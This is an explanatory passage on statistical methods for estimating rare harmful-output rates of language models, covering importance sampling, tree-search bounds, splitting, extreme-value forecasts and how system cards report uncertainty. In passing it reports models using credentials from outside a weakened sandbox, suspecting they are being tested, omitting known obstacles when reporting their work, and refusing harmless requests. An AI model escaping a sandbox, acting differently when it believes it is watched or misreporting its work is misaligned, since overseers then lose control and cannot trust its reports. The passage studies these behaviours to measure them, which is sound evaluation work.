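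*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) puts an interval around each of the judge's ratings, designed to contain the human rating about 90% of the time, and suggests that people first review the outputs whose ratings have wide intervals. The paper tests this method on summaries and reasoning. In a harm evaluation, reviewers should also read some outputs with narrow intervals, since the interval can be narrow even when the judge has misunderstood a harmful output.

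## Estimating harms too rare to see by plain sampling

The rule of three implies that an evaluator needs about 3 million harmless runs to show that a harm rate is below one in a million. Estimating a rate of one in a million to within 50% takes about 15 million runs. For a rate of one in a billion, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a 10% standard error requires about 10<sup>11</sup> runs. Some methods need fewer runs, but each relies on an extra assumption or gives a weaker result.

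### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the evaluator runs a different model, called the proposal, which produces harmful outputs more often than the model under test, the target. She then weights each harmful output by its probability under the target divided by its probability under the proposal. An output that the proposal produces a hundred times too often counts for one hundredth. If $P$ and $Q$ are the output probabilities of the target and the proposal, and $y_1,\ldots,y_n$ are the proposal's outputs, the estimated harm rate is

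$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}h(y_i)\,\frac{P(y_i\mid x)}{Q(y_i\mid x)}$$

The average of this estimate over many tests equals the true rate, because the proposal produces $y$ with probability $Q(y\mid x)$, and multiplying that by the weight gives $P(y\mid x)$. The only condition is that the proposal can produce every harmful output that the target can.

Suppose the target opens with a willing answer once in 1,000 runs, and one in ten willing answers is harmful. Its harm rate is then 1 in 10,000, and 1,000 plain runs would contain no harmful output about 90% of the time. The proposal opens willingly half the time and then continues as the target would, so 1,000 runs give about 50 harmful outputs. Each of these is 500 times as likely under the proposal as under the target, so its weight is 0.002. The estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 14% of the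 rate. Plain sampling would need about 530,000 runs for the same precision.

With a real model, an answer's weight is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences multiply. If the proposal makes each of an answer's 200 tokens 5% less likely than the target does, the answer's weight is more than 28,000. One such answer would outweigh everything else in the sample, so the proposal has to stay close to the target while still producing harmful answers more often.

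### A proposal built from the target

Angell and colleagues build their proposal by altering the target's internal activations. They average the activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and treat the difference as a direction associated with refusal. Partly removing that direction makes the model refuse less often. To limit the weights, they blend the altered model's token probabilities with the target's and, after a set number of tokens, sample the rest of the answer from the target alone, so every later ratio equals 1. They choose the settings with an automatic search on a tenth of the requests.

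Angell and colleagues tested five open models on the 313 harmful requests mentioned earlier. Sampling 10,000 answers per request instead of taking the single most probable one raised the share of requests with any harmful answer from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4 and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. Importance sampling with 1,000 answers per request mostly agreed with the 10,000 plain samples, and they report that it needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall. In tests on innocuous questions that tempt a model to flatter the user or invent facts, importance sampling helped most with flattery, the rarer fault.

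The agreement is good evidence only for rates that plain sampling can measure. Angell and colleagues left out every request with no harmful answer in 10,000 samples, which was about a quarter of the requests for Llama-3.1-8B and almost three-quarters for Phi-4. A request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 would drop out 90% of the time and otherwise enter the comparison with a measured rate at least ten times too high. Even 10 harmful answers in 10,000 give a 95% interval from 0.048% to 0.18% (the paper misprints the upper end as 0.018%). Some published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which plain sampling could not check.

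The judge's false alarms also distort these estimates, and they can outnumber real harms when harm is rare. Importance sampling makes false alarms easier to remove, because people can read all of the 50 or so flagged outputs in the example above.

To explain why small rates matter, Angell and colleagues consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. In a footnote, they equate the probability of at least one harmful output a day with the expected number, which is one. But the probability is 63%, because some days would have several harmful outputs and others none.

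Rewording a request can change its harm rate by far more than the sampling error in the estimate. Angell and colleagues had the model Grok-3 write 25 versions of each of 309 requests, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated harm rate was about 1 in 8 million in the original wording and 28% in the most harmful version. Choosing the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such jumps, but plain sampling also showed a large effect. Within 100 samples, 11 of 100 requests produced a harmful answer in the original wording, and 61 did in the version with the highest estimate. A tiny harm rate for one wording is therefore poor evidence about the same request in other wordings.

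### Harms that the proposal misses

An importance-sampling estimate can look precise while leaving out most of the harm. Suppose that in 3 runs out of 10,000, the target in the earlier example also opens with a refusal and then gives the dangerous details anyway, which raises its true harm rate to 4 in 10,000. The proposal refuses only half as often as the target, so it produces such an answer about 1.5 times in 10,000 runs.

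In 86% of tests with 1,000 runs, no such answer appears. The evaluator then reports a rate of about 1 in 10,000, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.3 in 10,000, and cannot tell from the data that the true rate is four times higher. In most of the other tests, one such answer appears with a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to about 21 in 10,000. Almost none of the estimates is close to the true rate, even though they are correct on average.

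Any proposal that makes some outputs more likely must make others less likely, because probabilities add up to 1. If an unforeseen harm is among the outputs made less likely, the evaluator has a lower chance of finding it than with plain sampling.

Yang and colleagues split the error into two parts. Let $r$ be the share of the proposal's outputs that are harmful, and let $D$ measure how much the mix of harmful outputs differs between the proposal and the target (it is the chi-square divergence between the two mixes). Then

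$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2}=\frac1n\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{D}{r}\right]$$

If we consider only willing answers, $r$ is 5% and $D$ is zero, which gives the 14% standard error. If we include the leaking refusals, $D$ is about 187 and the true standard error is 194% of the rate, which is worse than the 158% from 1,000 plain runs.

The evaluator can't reliably estimate $D$ from her sample, because the proposal hardly ever produces the outputs that contribute most to it. Analysts often check importance sampling with the effective sample size, which falls when a few outputs carry most of the weight. Yang and colleagues point out that the effective sample size can stay high however large $D$ is, because it depends only on the sampled outputs.

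Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) show this effect on a small story-writing model in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They used the method of Angell and colleagues to tune a proposal to find stories with a toxicity score of at least 5, then reused its outputs to estimate the probability of a score of at least 3. The estimate was 1.2 in 10,000, while the true figure, from about a million plain samples, was 2.9 in 10,000. The estimate was too low because the proposal had learned to produce the worst stories and missed many of the milder ones.

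The evaluator can limit the weights by choosing at random, before each run, whether to sample from the target or the proposal. If she uses each half the time and computes the weights for this mixture, no weight exceeds 2, so finding any kind of harm takes at most twice as many runs on average as with plain sampling. Blending the two at each token, as Angell and colleagues do, limits the weights much less. If the target contributes 10% at every token, the largest possible weight grows tenfold with each token until sampling switches to the target alone.

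To test importance sampling on much rarer events, Yang and colleagues chose events whose probability they could also calculate another way, such as the appearance of a particular token. A model assigns that token a probability at every step even when it never appears, and adding up these probabilities along ordinary outputs gives a precise reference figure. An evaluator whose judge is a list of forbidden tokens could use this calculation without a proposal distribution. Their method retrains the target's weights to favour the event and penalizes the retrained model for drifting too far from the original.

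For tokens with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting training. With 128 samples from GPT-2 Small, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average. An estimate that rough is still useful when plain sampling would find no cases. But the training signal in these tests was the token's own probability, and evaluators seldom have such a direct signal for harm.

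### A lower bound that is certain

Nazeri and colleagues avoid sampling error by treating a model's possible outputs as a tree that branches at each token, and adding up the probabilities of the harmful paths they find. Suppose a search finds one harmful path with probability 0.003% and another with probability 0.001%. A run can follow only one path, so the harm rate is at least 0.004%.

The search repeatedly extends the most promising partial answer, scoring each one by its probability and by how closely the model's internal activations resemble those for harmful answers. When the judge marks a partial answer harmful, the search adds its probability to the total and stops extending it. A poor score wastes computation but can't make the bound wrong. The method does require that a harmful partial answer stays harmful no matter how it continues. This is true for the word lists used as judges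 in most of the experiments, but a judge that reads whole answers might mark one harmless if it ends by correcting itself. Word lists also count an answer as harmful when a listed word appears only in a warning.

The lower bounds are often too small to be useful in practice. In one experiment with Phi-4, the bound was about 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup>, which proves that the model can produce an output the judge marks harmful but gives almost no information about how often it does. Plain sampling found no harmful outputs in that experiment, but its budget was only 1,000 tokens, enough for about 12 answers, so its 95% interval ran from 0 to 26%.

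In two further experiments with Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 1.0, plain sampling with the same small budget found harmful outputs in 2.5% to 10% of runs. Its Clopper-Pearson lower limits were between 0.06% and 2.7%, while the tree bounds were between about 10<sup>−16</sup> and 10<sup>−8</sup>. Plain sampling was far more informative there, although its limits hold with 95% confidence and the tree bounds are certain.

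The certainty applies only to the sampling settings that the search used. The software kept only the 10 or 20 most probable tokens at each step and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1, so each probability was higher than in the full model. The algorithm multiplies these rescaled probabilities. If the 10 most probable tokens hold 95% of the probability at every step, the cut makes a branch of 50 tokens about 13 times as likely. A bound computed with the cut may therefore be false for the model without it.

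The bound also depends heavily on how the search is set up. For one prompt, allowing 20 tokens per step instead of 10 raised the bound from about 10<sup>−17</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. This difference comes mainly from whether the search happened to find a relatively likely harmful branch, since limiting the tokens changes the model's behaviour only slightly.

The method gives no upper bound on the harm rate, because the unexplored branches might all be harmful. In principle, the evaluator could get one by adding up the probabilities of complete harmless outputs and subtracting the total from 1. But to show that the harm rate is below one in a million, she would have to find harmless outputs with a total probability of more than 99.9999%, which is hopeless when a model can word a refusal in countless ways.

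### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Splitting methods reach a rare event through a series of less rare ones. If one run in ten passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a higher threshold, and so on, six steps lead to an event with a probability of one in a million. With thresholds $b_1<b_2<\cdots<b_m$ on a score $S$ that rises with severity,

$$P(S\ge b_m)=P(S\ge b_1)\prod_{j=2}^{m}P(S\ge b_j\mid S\ge b_{j-1})$$

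The number of runs needed grows with the number of steps, which *SCARCE* (2026) notes is proportional to the logarithm of $1/p$. Plain sampling needs a number of runs proportional to $1/p$. With 1,000 runs at each of six steps, the standard error would be about 23% of the rate if all the runs were independent. Plain sampling would need over 18 million runs to match that. In practice, runs at the later steps resemble one another, so the real error is larger.

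Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply splitting to prompts with a method called RARETRAP. It needs only a model's answers:

1. Draw 1,000 artificial prompts, each a sequence of 40 tokens that a random procedure picks with the help of a small open model, and score the answers.
2. Set a threshold that the top 100 answers pass.
3. Make small random changes to those 100 prompts. Keep a changed prompt only if its answer also passes the threshold, and continue until there are 1,000 again.
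4. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches the level of interest.

The scores measured how long or repetitive an answer was, not how harmful. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the thresholds rose from 492 tokens to 1,022, then 2,243 and 6,000. About 23% of the answers in the last set reached 6,000 tokens, so the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.23, or 2.3 in 10,000. This took 3,700 runs, and the same number of plain runs would have produced no answer that long about 42% of the time. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, the estimated probability of reaching 20,000 tokens was 1.3%. Splitting used 1,900 runs for this estimate and gained little, because the same number of plain runs would have produced about 25 such answers.

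Eshra and colleagues stress that these probabilities describe the artificial prompts, not real use. For Qwen3.8-27B, the estimated probability of extreme repetition fell from 5.0% to 0.09% when a different small model picked the tokens. The researchers checked the method against plain sampling in four cases and do not claim that it is accurate for much rarer events.

Applying the method to harm requires a score that rises as an answer gets closer to being harmful. Length rises gradually, but a judge's verdict is often yes or no, and two refusals may look equally safe even though only one is close to failing. Answers must also pass the final threshold exactly when they are harmful, as *SCARCE* requires. Otherwise, the method estimates the probability of a high score, which may be only weakly related to harm.

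Liu and colleagues instead split partial answers to a single prompt. Suppose the model starts 1,000 answers, each with a weight of 1/1,000, and after a few tokens 10 of them look more likely than the rest to end in harm. The algorithm replaces these 10 with 500 copies that share their combined weight of 1%, and thins the other 990 to 500 that share the remaining 99%. The model then continues all 1,000. If 25 of the copies and none of the others end in harm, the estimated harm rate is 25/500 of 1%, or 0.05%. The estimate is unbiased however the algorithm chooses which answers to copy, but a poor choice makes it very noisy. The 500 copies also come from at most 10 openings, so they provide much less information than 500 independent answers.

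In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, splitting came closer to the true rates than the importance sampling of Angell and colleagues did. The true rates for three categories of harm, estimated from 10,000 plain samples, were 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%. With 1,024 answers per test and five tests of each method, splitting was off by 14%, 16% and 26%, and importance sampling by 31%, 44% and 129%. But these harms aren't very rare, and by the binomial formula, plain sampling with the same budget would typically be off by about 9%, 7% and 28%. The comparison was also a poor test of importance sampling, because in the first two categories the proposal produced harmful answers less often than the target did.

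For a rarer event, a toxic story with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the best version of splitting was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. This version grouped early partial answers by the model's internal activations. Grouping them by toxicity score alone was less efficient than plain sampling, because it is hard to tell from the first few words of a story how toxic it will become.

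Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, start from one complete answer and repeatedly change it. At each step, the algorithm cuts the answer at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favours extreme scores. Runs with different strengths of this bias cover different parts of the range of scores, and reweighting combines them into one distribution. The researchers tested the method on an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, and estimated how often it produces text that is very hard to read. With about 400 million tokens, the method estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than plain sampling could.

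Doubling the number of steps changed some of the smallest estimates by nearly 100%, so those estimates are reliable only to about an order of magnitude. The method can also get stuck, because each new answer starts from the previous one. When Yang and colleagues tried it on events with known probabilities below about 1 in 100,000, it never found them.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Jones and colleagues use the harm rates of a small set of test queries to forecast the highest rate among the many more queries that users will send. They use extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three families of curves, so the highest values in a small sample can be used to estimate the highest values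 in a larger one.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 test queries have harm rates above one in a million, 10 have rates above 1 in 100,000, and one has a rate above 1 in 10,000. Each tenfold rise in the rate cuts the number of queries tenfold. If this continues, the worst of a million queries will have a harm rate of about 10%. If each further tenfold rise instead cuts the number a hundredfold, the worst rate will be only about 0.3%. The test can hardly distinguish these cases, because they differ only at rates above 1 in 10,000, where it has a single query.

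Jones and colleagues suggest uncertainty estimates for their forecasts as a possible extension. The forecasts assume that future queries will be the same kind as the test queries and differ only in number. Attackers who adapt their requests to the model would break this assumption. A developer can partly compensate by tracking the highest rate among real queries after release and updating the forecast.

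The method needs a harm rate for each test query, which is expensive to measure. As a substitute, Jones and colleagues used the probability of one specific answer written in advance. When that answer is harmful, its probability can't exceed the query's harm rate, but it may be far lower, because the model can be harmful in many other words. Angell and colleagues replace this substitute with importance-sampling estimates of the whole harm rate. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of queries with a harm rate of at most $\tau$, the probability that the worst of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is

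$$1-F(\tau)^n$$

If 1% of test queries have harm rates above 10%, there is a 63% chance that 100 new queries will include at least one with a rate that high.

Angell and colleagues tested this on the 7,725 reworded requests, using a random 30% to predict the rest, and the predictions were accurate. The test was fairly easy, because the set to be predicted was only 2.3 times as large as the sample and most requests had versions in both. They also took $F$ directly from the observed rates instead of fitting an extreme-value curve. This avoids guessing the curve's shape, but the forecast then gives no chance of a rate higher than the highest one observed.

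### Choosing a method

| Method | Access needed | Result | Guarantee or estimate | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Outputs | Lower and upper limits | Guarantee at a stated confidence | Needs millions of runs for rates near one in a million |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues; Yang and colleagues) | Model weights and token probabilities | Harm rate for one prompt | Estimate, correct on average | The proposal misses a kind of harm |
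| Tree search (Nazeri and colleagues) | Internal activations and token probabilities | Lower bound for one prompt | Certain under the sampling settings used | The bound is too small to be useful |
| Splitting partial answers (Liu and colleagues) | Ability to continue partial answers; activations for the best version | Harm rate for one prompt | Estimate, correct on average | Early text gives no sign of later harm |
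| Splitting prompts (Eshra and colleagues) | Outputs | Rate over artificial prompts | Estimate | No graded score for harm; the prompts are unlike real use |
| Biased rewriting (Dorman and colleagues) | Ability to continue partial answers | Distribution of a score for one prompt | Estimate | The search gets stuck |
| Extreme-value forecast (Jones and colleagues) | Harm rates for a sample of queries | Worst rate among many queries | Estimate | The tail has another shape, or users send new kinds of query |

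Only plain sampling gives a guaranteed upper limit, which a safety claim needs. The other methods are better for finding harm and estimating roughly how common the known kinds are. An evaluator who uses one should therefore publish the plain-sampling limit beside its result. For example, if importance sampling puts prompt B's harm rate at 1 in 100,000, that estimate covers only the kinds of harm that the proposal produced. The total harm rate could still be as high as 3.0%, the upper limit from the 100 harmless plain runs.

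## Reporting a propensity so that others can use it

Readers can use a harm rate from someone else's test only if they know what the evaluator counted, what the test conditions were, and what the interval covers. Most published harm rates for leading models appear in system cards, the documents in which companies describe their tests of a new model.

### What system cards print

In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives the share of harmful requests on which a model's response did not assist the harm. The requests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. Subtracting the published figures from 100% gives these harm rates:

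| Model | API, no system prompt | Claude.ai, with its system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% (± 0.73) | 0.47% (± 0.08) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% (± 0.16) | 1.46% (± 0.14) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% (± 0.15) | 0.80% (± 0.07) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% (± 0.21) | 0.46% (± 0.07) |

Neither the published table nor its caption defines the ± or gives the number of outputs. If ± 0.73 is one standard error, it implies about 950 independent outputs, or about 3,600 if it is a 95% margin. The ± for Fable 5.1 is 4.6 times the one for Opus 5 in the same column, but the difference between their rates explains a factor of only 1.2. Anthropic may have used fewer outputs for Fable 5.1 or calculated the error differently.

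The conditions matter far more here than the sampling error. Fable 5.1's harm rate is eleven times higher without the system prompt than with it. Fable 5.1 is also more harmful than Opus 5 on the API but less harmful on Claude.ai. Anthropic is right to report the two conditions in separate columns, because an average would hide this reversal.

The card also explains what its judge counts as a failure. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API comes from requests about illegal substances. In one case the model declined to name an injection dose and then described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic deliberately grades such answers as failures to see more kinds of error, and notes that many of these answers discouraged drug use. A reader who would not call them harmful should expect a lower rate under their own definition.

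The same card reports that Fable 5.1 never declined a harmless request on the API, an over-refusal rate of 0%. This is the only figure in that table without a ±, probably because the textbook formula gives a margin of zero here. If the test had 10,000 independent outputs, the one-sided 95% upper limit would be 0.03%. Fable 5's rate of 0.01% would be below that limit, so the two models might not differ.

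For a new test of political influence operations, Anthropic's experts wrote 16 scenarios, and a Claude model playing the user turned each into 10 conversations. If a model behaved well in all 160, treating the conversations as independent would give an upper limit of 1.9% on the rate of bad conversations. But if the conversations within a scenario always turn out alike, there are only 16 independent observations, and the limit is 17%. Reporting the number of scenarios as well as the number of conversations lets readers calculate both limits.

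Plain counts can be more useful than a percentage with an undefined margin. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 with 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries, and obtained useful information on none of the harmful queries and two of the dual-use ones. Readers can calculate 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals from these counts, which are 0% to 3.6% for harmful queries and 0.2% to 7.0% for dual-use queries. These rates are per query under sustained attack, so they aren't comparable with rates for single answers.

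Press coverage usually omits the little information on uncertainty that the cards contain. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.1 in 21%. If the test consisted of one run on each of 1,800 independent scenarios, the intervals for the first two models would be about 2.4% to 4.0% and 2.5% to 4.2%. The test therefore doesn't show which of the two does this less often, but the improvement over Mythos 5.1 is far too large to be due to chance.

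Most of those scenarios had no solution inside the sandbox, so 3.1% isn't the rate for ordinary tasks. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real settings harder to predict, and no interval computed from the test results accounts for that uncertainty.

A report should give the number of opportunities the model had for each behaviour, because this can be much smaller than the total number of runs. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated audit of Opus 5.5 used about 2,000 scenarios. If a behaviour never appears in 2,000 independent runs, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its rate is 0.15%. If only 50 of the scenarios give the model an opportunity for it, the limit is 5.8%.

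Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the model's election integrity results as slightly lower than Opus 5's but "within the margin of error". Readers need the interval for the difference to judge whether the two models are equally good, which is how they can easily interpret that phrase.

### How OpenAI's tests define the rate

The choice of test items can greatly affect a harm rate. In one card, OpenAI describes its main harm benchmark as conversations representative of "challenging examples from production data". The resulting rate applies to difficult conversations, and the rate over all conversations is probably much lower.

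For a jailbreak test in the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI removed every example that all its models, including the older GPT-4o, had consistently handled safely. This makes differences between models easier to see but raises the measured rate of harmful answers. If a model gives harmful answers to 2% of 1,000 prompts and the evaluator removes 600 prompts that it always answers safely, the rate becomes 5%. The test would also miss a new model's failures on the removed prompts. OpenAI traced some of the recorded errors in this test to the grader, but correcting the measured rate also requires the grader's error rates.

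The card for GPT-5.6 replaces single performance scores with a curve across levels of reasoning effort, the amount of thinking the model does before answering. This format would suit harm rates well, since giving a rate and an interval at each level would let customers look up the rate for the setting they use. OpenAI also warns that its figures for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ from those in earlier cards, and Anthropic gives a similar warning about updates to its tests. Readers should therefore compare models within one card rather than across cards.

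OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour based on simulated traffic in the company's internal coding tool. Such traffic is closer to a usage profile than a list of difficult prompts is, at least for that tool.

A report may also describe a difference in propensity without giving numbers. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that the new models performed like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. This could mean a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 10% to 20%. Detecting the first would take tens of thousands of runs, while detecting the second would take only a few hundred.

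Even a model's name may not identify what an evaluator tested. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of whether variants of the model with different safeguards would help someone evade screening. An early variant without the separate biological classifiers rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. All variants with the full production safeguards also refused every request. "GPT-6.2 Astra's refusal rate" could be close to 0% or exactly 100%, depending on the variant.

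### The charge that companies neglect uncertainty

The essay *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (March 2025) accuses AI companies of publishing single figures without intervals, even when they test for extreme risks. It argues that system cards in general lacked any measure of robustness, and calls for industry standards because companies have little incentive to develop thorough tests on their own.

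The statistician Andrew Gelman was more cautious. He said he didn't know enough about language model evaluations to explain the omission, and imagined that some of them do report uncertainty. He advised repeating the computation from different starting points, which gives an approximate lower bound on one part of the uncertainty. But repetition can miss even that part. It shows no variation for a simple regression, which reaches the same solution from every starting point, or for a language model at temperature 0 on deterministic software. Gelman wrote that going further requires modeling how the data arose, either explicitly or by resampling them.

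Ted Sanders, who works at OpenAI, replied on Gelman's blog that the company measures error bars internally. He blamed their absence from publications on historical convention, laziness and the need to write for a worldwide audience. He also pointed out that the sample size can be ambiguous. His example has 3 topics, 150 questions, 10 answers per question and one trained model. At a harm rate of 3%, the standard error is 0.44 percentage points if all 1,500 answers are independent, and 1.4 points if the ten answers to each question always agree.

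Sanders's example is a good reason to explain an error bar rather than omit it, because readers without one face the same ambiguity with less information. Having only a single trained model is a limited problem, because everyone who uses a released model gets that same model. Variation between training runs matters only for claims about the training method.

By September 2026 the essay's complaint no longer fitted Anthropic's main harm tables, which print a ± beside nearly every rate. Readers still lack the information to interpret these figures, such as the kind of interval and the number of outputs behind it. The same card describes a test with an automated attacker in which Anthropic settled on eight runs per model "for tighter error bars", but eight is not many. If the attacker fails at a task all eight times, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its success rate is still 31%.

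Missing test conditions are a broader problem than missing intervals. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models. It found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting that another lab would need to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the prompt template. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the developers' records contained none of these settings and the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them. The data come from shared repositories, so the audit may have missed settings reported in a company's own documents.

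In the audit, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a result from only one party. Where several organizations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Because so many settings were unrecorded, it is hard to know whether chance, different conditions or a different scoring rule caused the gaps.

Reuel and colleagues propose a standard record that traces each score to the benchmark, subset and metric behind it. For a harm rate, the record might link Anthropic's overall figure to the result for Hindi requests about illegal substances, tested without a system prompt. Evaluators don't have to complete every field, so they can begin with what they have. But the record leaves out decisions made before the test, such as how many runs to make, which belong in separate documents. Readers need those decisions to interpret the interval.

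### What official guidance asks for

Evaluators who look for official advice on reporting a propensity will find little that addresses it directly. NIST opened its draft AI 800-2 for comment from January to March 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as preliminary and voluntary guidance in three parts: choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. It covers automated benchmarks, and NIST expects to write further guidelines for other types of evaluation. (NIST AI 800-3 supplies statistical models for the same kind of benchmark.)

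In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the European Union and Japan, published *Best Practice*, guidance for outside evaluators that builds on the NIST draft. The guidance mainly covers capability and expressly leaves out propensity evaluations. It also leaves out red-teaming, agent testing and the interpretation of results.

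Some of its advice applies here too. Evaluators should define exactly what they are measuring before they start, list what the definition excludes, and check an automated grader against human judgements on a representative sample. This last check isn't enough for rare harms, because a representative sample contains too few harmful outputs to show how many the grader misses.

The network also suggests that an evaluator looking for the upper limit of a model's capability may change the prompts between runs to reduce refusals. This would distort a propensity test, where refusals are part of the result. If an evaluator rewords a request until the model complies, then reports the rate for the final wording, she has measured a different condition from the one she started with. The network asks evaluators to record every change and its effect, so readers can at least see what happened.

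The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further by requiring model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A narrow interval doesn't demonstrate any of these by itself. The requirement, which the network's guidance notes, is in an appendix to the Code's safety and security chapter. Internal validity means that the result reflects the model and not a flaw in the method. For a harm rate, it depends on the judge's errors and on whether the runs are independent. External validity means that the result carries over to real conditions, which depends on the usage profile. Reproducibility requires a full list of the evaluation's conditions.

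### Can one rate state a propensity?

Companies now use the word "propensity" in their reports. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, lists a section in the card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on the propensity to publish harmful content to public package registries, the online libraries from which programmers download code. A single rate can describe a propensity under one set of conditions, but readers usually want to know about conditions that nobody tested.

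Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that an overall rate is a poor guide to how a model will behave on a different mix of questions. Their example is a model that prefers red to blue and has to pick the pot containing more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. A model with a slight preference would therefore fail 90% of a test in which 90% of the questions were of the first kind, and 10% of a test with the proportions reversed, even though its preference is the same in both.

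Another objection is that rates mix propensity with capability. In a harm test, a weak model may comply with a request for dangerous instructions but get them wrong. If the judge marks the useless instructions as harmless, the low harm rate reflects the model's limited capability, and a more capable successor with the same propensity could have a much higher rate.

Their alternative places a model's tendency at a point $\theta$ on a scale. Each question has a band from $b_l$ to $b_u$, and the model is likely to succeed if $\theta$ lies inside it. Standard models of ability need only one limit, because more ability never hurts. A tendency such as caution can be too weak or too strong. The probability of success is

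$$P(\text{success})=\frac{\sigma\big(a'(\theta-b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a'(b_u-\theta)\big)}{\sigma(a'r)^2},\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The first factor in the numerator is small when the tendency is too weak, and the second is small when it is too strong. The denominator makes the probability 1 in the middle of the band, and $r$ is half the band's width. The steepness is $a'=a+e^{1/r}-1$, so narrower bands have sharper edges, which keeps the probability near one half at the band's limits.

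One of their questions offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, at $15. The band for this question runs from −3 to 1 on their scale of risk aversion. With $a=1$, the formula gives a model at −1 a 100% chance of choosing correctly, a model at 0 a 90% chance, and a model at 1 a 54% chance. A model at 2 has a 17% chance because it is so cautious that it usually takes the $10.

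To find the bands, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote scoring guides with levels from −3 to +3, and GPT-4.1 applied them to each question. They then chose the value of $\theta$ that made a model's successes and failures most probable. The experiments covered four tendencies: colour preference, risk aversion, extraversion, and answering when one doesn't know. They used easy multiple-choice questions so that lack of ability would rarely cause an error.

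In tests on six families of language models, with each tendency pushed in both directions, the method could measure how far a tendency had shifted. Values estimated on one benchmark also predicted behaviour on tasks outside it. Tendencies and capabilities together predicted success better than either did alone.

None of the four tendencies is a harm, and deliberate pushes may produce larger and tidier shifts than ordinary use. The estimate also depends on GPT-4.1 placing the bands correctly. The approach can still be adapted to harm. A model can't be too unwilling to comply with a plainly harmful request, so only the upper limit on willingness matters, and the formula reduces to an ordinary S-shaped curve. If the curve is equally steep for every request, a change in conditions that shifts the model's willingness changes the log-odds of harm by the same amount for every request.

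Suppose prompt A gives 3 harmful outputs in 100 runs, and 12 in 100 when a system prompt describes the user as a safety researcher. The log-odds rise by about 1.5. If the shift is the same on other prompts, a harm rate of 0.1% would rise to about 0.44%, and a rate of 30% to about 65%. An evaluator can test these predictions, which she couldn't derive from prompt A's two rates without assuming how the shift carries over. The estimate is rough because there were so few harmful outputs. The 95% interval for the shift runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the predicted rate for the 0.1% prompt could be anything from 0.12% to 1.6%.

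A value of $\theta$ can't replace the harm rates in a report. A customer who reads that a model's willingness $\theta$ is 0.7 can't tell from that how often it will produce harmful output. The evaluator should publish the rate under each condition first, and add $\theta$ only after checking that it predicts results on prompts not used to estimate it.

### A reporting form

The form below reports results for prompts A and B on an invented model M, using judge J and the calibration labels from earlier. The right-hand column shows how a careless report might present the same test.

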